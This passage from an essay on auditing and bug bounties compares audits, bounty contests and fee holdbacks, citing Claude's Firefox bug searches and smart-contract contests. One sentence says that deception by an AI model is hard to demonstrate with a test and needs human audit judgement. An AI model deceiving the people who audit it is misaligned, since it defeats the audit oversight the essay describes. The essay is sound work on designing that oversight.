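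Checking the reports can cost more than producing them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines a two-week search of Firefox's code by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Nobody has published what the search cost, so the paper uses illustrative figures. On those figures, running the AI would cost $227 to $909 for each accepted vulnerability, and checking reports would cost $255 to $2,545. These amounts exclude the cost of writing and reviewing the repairs.

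By April 2026, Mozilla was running such searches itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security bug fixes that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's staff found 271 of the bugs with one AI model, and outsiders reported 41, about 10%. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Developers may soon have little need to pay auditors or bounty hunters to find flaws like these. Mozilla's system works well because the AI writes and runs a test that demonstrates the bug, and can discard a suspected bug it fails to reproduce. A test that demonstrates deception by an AI model is much harder to write. Finding flaws like deception still takes human judgement, so audits suit them better than bounties.

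### Contests with a jury

Some software companies already combine audits with bounties. Code4rena runs contests to find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Each contest covers one project, as an audit does, but many people compete and earn money only for what they find. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) counts more than 450 of these contests. It argues that the contests push people to look beyond flaws that machines can easily detect, whereas a private audit depends on the perspectives of a few people.

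According to *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025), a jury of experienced auditors reviews the reports with the project's developers, and rewards range from $20,000 to $1 million, depending on how serious the flaws are and how many people report the same one. The jury makes it harder for a developer to reject a valid report, though the developers' involvement might still influence close decisions.

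Contests don't find problems outside their scope. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) compares four years of published audit findings with thefts. Stolen private keys, phishing and attacks through other companies' software caused about 47% of the losses but accounted for almost none of the findings, because the auditors were reviewing code. A bounty on the same code would have missed them too. An AI developer that wants more of its risks examined should therefore give its auditor the internal systems and the risk reports, and leave more of the public product to bounty hunters.

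### A bounty after the audit

Some overlap is still useful, because a bounty opened after an audit can expose what the auditor missed or left out. In the invented example, the 200-day audit leaves an average of 0.5 flaws that hunters could reach. At $50,000 a flaw, they could expect to earn about $20,000 between them instead of $150,000. Most would go elsewhere, so a lack of bounty reports would be weak evidence of the audit's quality.

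To keep total bounty payments at $150,000, the developer would have to offer about $370,000 per flaw. The audit and bounty together would then cost $600,000 and find about 4.7 flaws. Running the bounty first, at $50,000 per flaw, would cost the same and find as many. Starting with the audit has the advantage of making the bounty a test of the auditor. By offering the larger reward, the developer also shows confidence in the audit.

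A single discovery by bounty hunters doesn't prove that the audit was bad. If they search as hard as before, they have a 35% chance of finding at least one flaw that a diligent 200-day audit missed, and a 94% chance if the auditor stopped on day 41. Two or more discoveries are much stronger evidence, since they would follow only 5% of diligent audits but 69% of short ones.

### Holding back part of the fee

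The developer can give the auditor a stake in this test. Suppose it pays a fixed fee but holds back $200,000 until the bounty has run for six months. Each time a hunter finds a flaw that the auditor didn't report, the auditor loses $50,000, which pays the hunter's reward.

A flaw that the auditor fails to report has, on average, a 60% chance of being found through the bounty, so reporting it saves the auditor $30,000. A reported flaw is then worth $90,000 to the auditor, including the $60,000 in reputation. The auditor now works for 81 days instead of 41 and expects to find 2.8 flaws instead of 1.7.

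However, the auditor will tend to put the extra effort into the flaws that hunters were most likely to find without its help. Reporting a public flaw saves the auditor $37,500 on average, while reporting an internal one saves nothing, because no hunter could have found it. To counter this, the contract would need to set aside a minimum number of days for internal systems.

Holding back money also does too little to prevent softened reports. The auditor that feared losing its client was $90,000 better off hiding a flaw. With the money held back, it would still be $60,000 better off. Reporting the flaw would be more profitable only if each missed flaw cost the auditor more than $150,000. Few small auditors could wait six months for that much money, or risk losing it through bad luck.

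It is hard to know whether any AI audit works this way. The nearest known practice is in bounties. Oyama and colleagues note that since July 2023 Sherlock, a platform for smart-contract security, has withheld payments from bounty hunters who have not yet submitted enough valid reports. This rule protects Sherlock from spam but doesn't penalise anyone for missing a flaw.

An auditor with money at stake would also want a narrow bounty. The developer will probably ask the auditor for advice on the rules, because the auditor knows the system well. After 81 days of work, the auditor expects to lose about $67,000 of the held-back money, but would lose only half of that if it persuaded the developer to exclude half of the product from the bounty. The developer might not object, since a narrower bounty also means less triage and less embarrassment.

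A better rule would open the bounty to every part of the public product that the auditor claims in its report to have examined. The auditor could then narrow the bounty only by reporting that it had examined less. The contract should also specify the model version, so that the auditor doesn't pay for flaws that a later update introduced.

Collusion is also a risk. One of the auditor's employees could keep a flaw out of the report and tip off a friend, who would collect the reward. If the reward comes out of the auditor's fee, the auditor has good reason to watch for this.

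### Auditing the bounty

An auditor can check how a developer treats bounty hunters. With access to the developer's records, the auditor can compare reports marked as duplicates with the earlier reports, rerun the prompts in rejected reports, check severity ratings against the published rules, and see how long the developer took to fix serious flaws.

Rechecking rejected reports needn't be expensive. Suppose a developer has rejected 400 reports, 20 of which were valid. An auditor that rechecks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. At two hours per report, the work would take 15 days and cost $30,000. These rechecks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, and a developer that expects them has less to gain from rejecting valid reports.

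The developer may still choose and pay this auditor, which would give the auditor the usual reasons to be lenient. Hunters can partly check the auditor's work, because each knows what happened to their own report. If they could nominate rejected reports for the sample, the auditor would find it harder to overlook the worst cases. The auditor whose fee depends on the bounty should not do this job, because each rejected report it found valid could cost it $50,000.
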